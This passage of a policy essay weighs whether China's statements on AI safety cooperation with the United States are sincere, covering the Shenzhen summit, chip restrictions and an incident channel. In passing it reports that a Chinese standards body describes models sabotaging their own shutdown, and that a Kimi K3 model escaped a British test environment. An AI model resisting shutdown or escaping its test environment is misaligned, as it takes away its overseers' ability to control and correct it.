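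The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the agreement does not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting, and until Beijing confirms it, the only evidence is Bessent's interview. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to giving formal approval. In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

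It is unclear whether the separate AI exchange due in November took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, and a week later a caption to an opinion piece in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the exchange as planned for that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin piece, wants the two sides to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

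The dispute over chips could still end the talks. Washington tightened its restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disagreement remained unresolved after the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new restrictions among the threats to the whole US-China relationship.

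### Promising signals or cheap talk

MIRI, the American institute that campaigns on extinction risk, thinks China means what it says. Its July 2026 memo collects Chinese statements and concludes that the country has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The first statement listed is Xi's line about loss of control. In another, from Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

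Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and would gain from making it whether or not it was true. Much of MIRI's list fits that description. China was behind the United States in AI when Ding spoke, and the country that is behind in a race benefits if everyone agrees to stop. Xi's call for human control came with a complaint about the "overstretching" of national security, and that complaint also served China's interests. MIRI also chose only encouraging statements, and mixed officials with scientists. In April 2026 Zeng Yi told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. He has said such things for years, which is good evidence of his own views but not of Chinese officials' views.

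Graylin and colleagues set out the sceptics' case. Sceptics argue that removing a company from an American blacklist gives China real technology in exchange for goodwill. They also argue that joint work on "safety" could lend respectability to Chinese censorship, which the same word covers, and that WAICO could spread Chinese standards under an international name. Graylin accepts most of this as an account of China's motives, but replies that an arrangement that requires little of Beijing can still be worth having if it lets each side check something it could not check before. A shared set of tests would meet that condition, unlike a joint declaration on human control.

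The dispute is partly about which audience one looks at. Empty statements are easiest to make to foreigners. When the Party tells its own officials to oversee AI safety, or its standards committee describes models that sabotage their own shutdown, someone in the system has to do work as a result. Those texts are better evidence of sincerity than anything in MIRI's memo except Xi's speech, which Chinese officials also have to study. They show that parts of the state take the danger seriously, but not that China would give up anything for cooperation.

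The events of the autumn offer slightly more evidence. China accepted the incident channel without getting any concession on chips, and Xi repeated his request for coordination three days after Washington had tightened the restrictions. He could have withheld cooperation, as China did in July 2024 when it suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Still, keeping an unused channel open requires nothing of China, and Xi had many other reasons to be pleasant to Trump that week.

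A Chinese analyst who compiled a memo of promising American statements for Beijing would face the same objection. Bessent offers to compare tests, but *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity.

Better evidence of China's commitment would be an action that a government only talking about cooperation would avoid. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model escaped from a British test environment, and an American company made the escape public. If Chinese officials warned Washington about the next such case before anyone else had noticed, they would be providing that kind of evidence, because the warning would embarrass a leading Chinese company in front of a rival. Silence would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that nothing had happened or that nobody had reported it. It would be strong evidence against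 China's commitment only if a serious incident came to light later and no warning had been sent through the channel.

China could also let foreign testers examine a leading model before its release, or have WAICO fund evaluation as well as training. The strongest evidence would probably come from domestic law. If the broad AI law that China is researching allowed a tester to block the release of a dangerous model, Chinese developers would lose sales and prestige whatever the United States did, and foreign governments would no longer have to rely on speeches to judge China's intentions.
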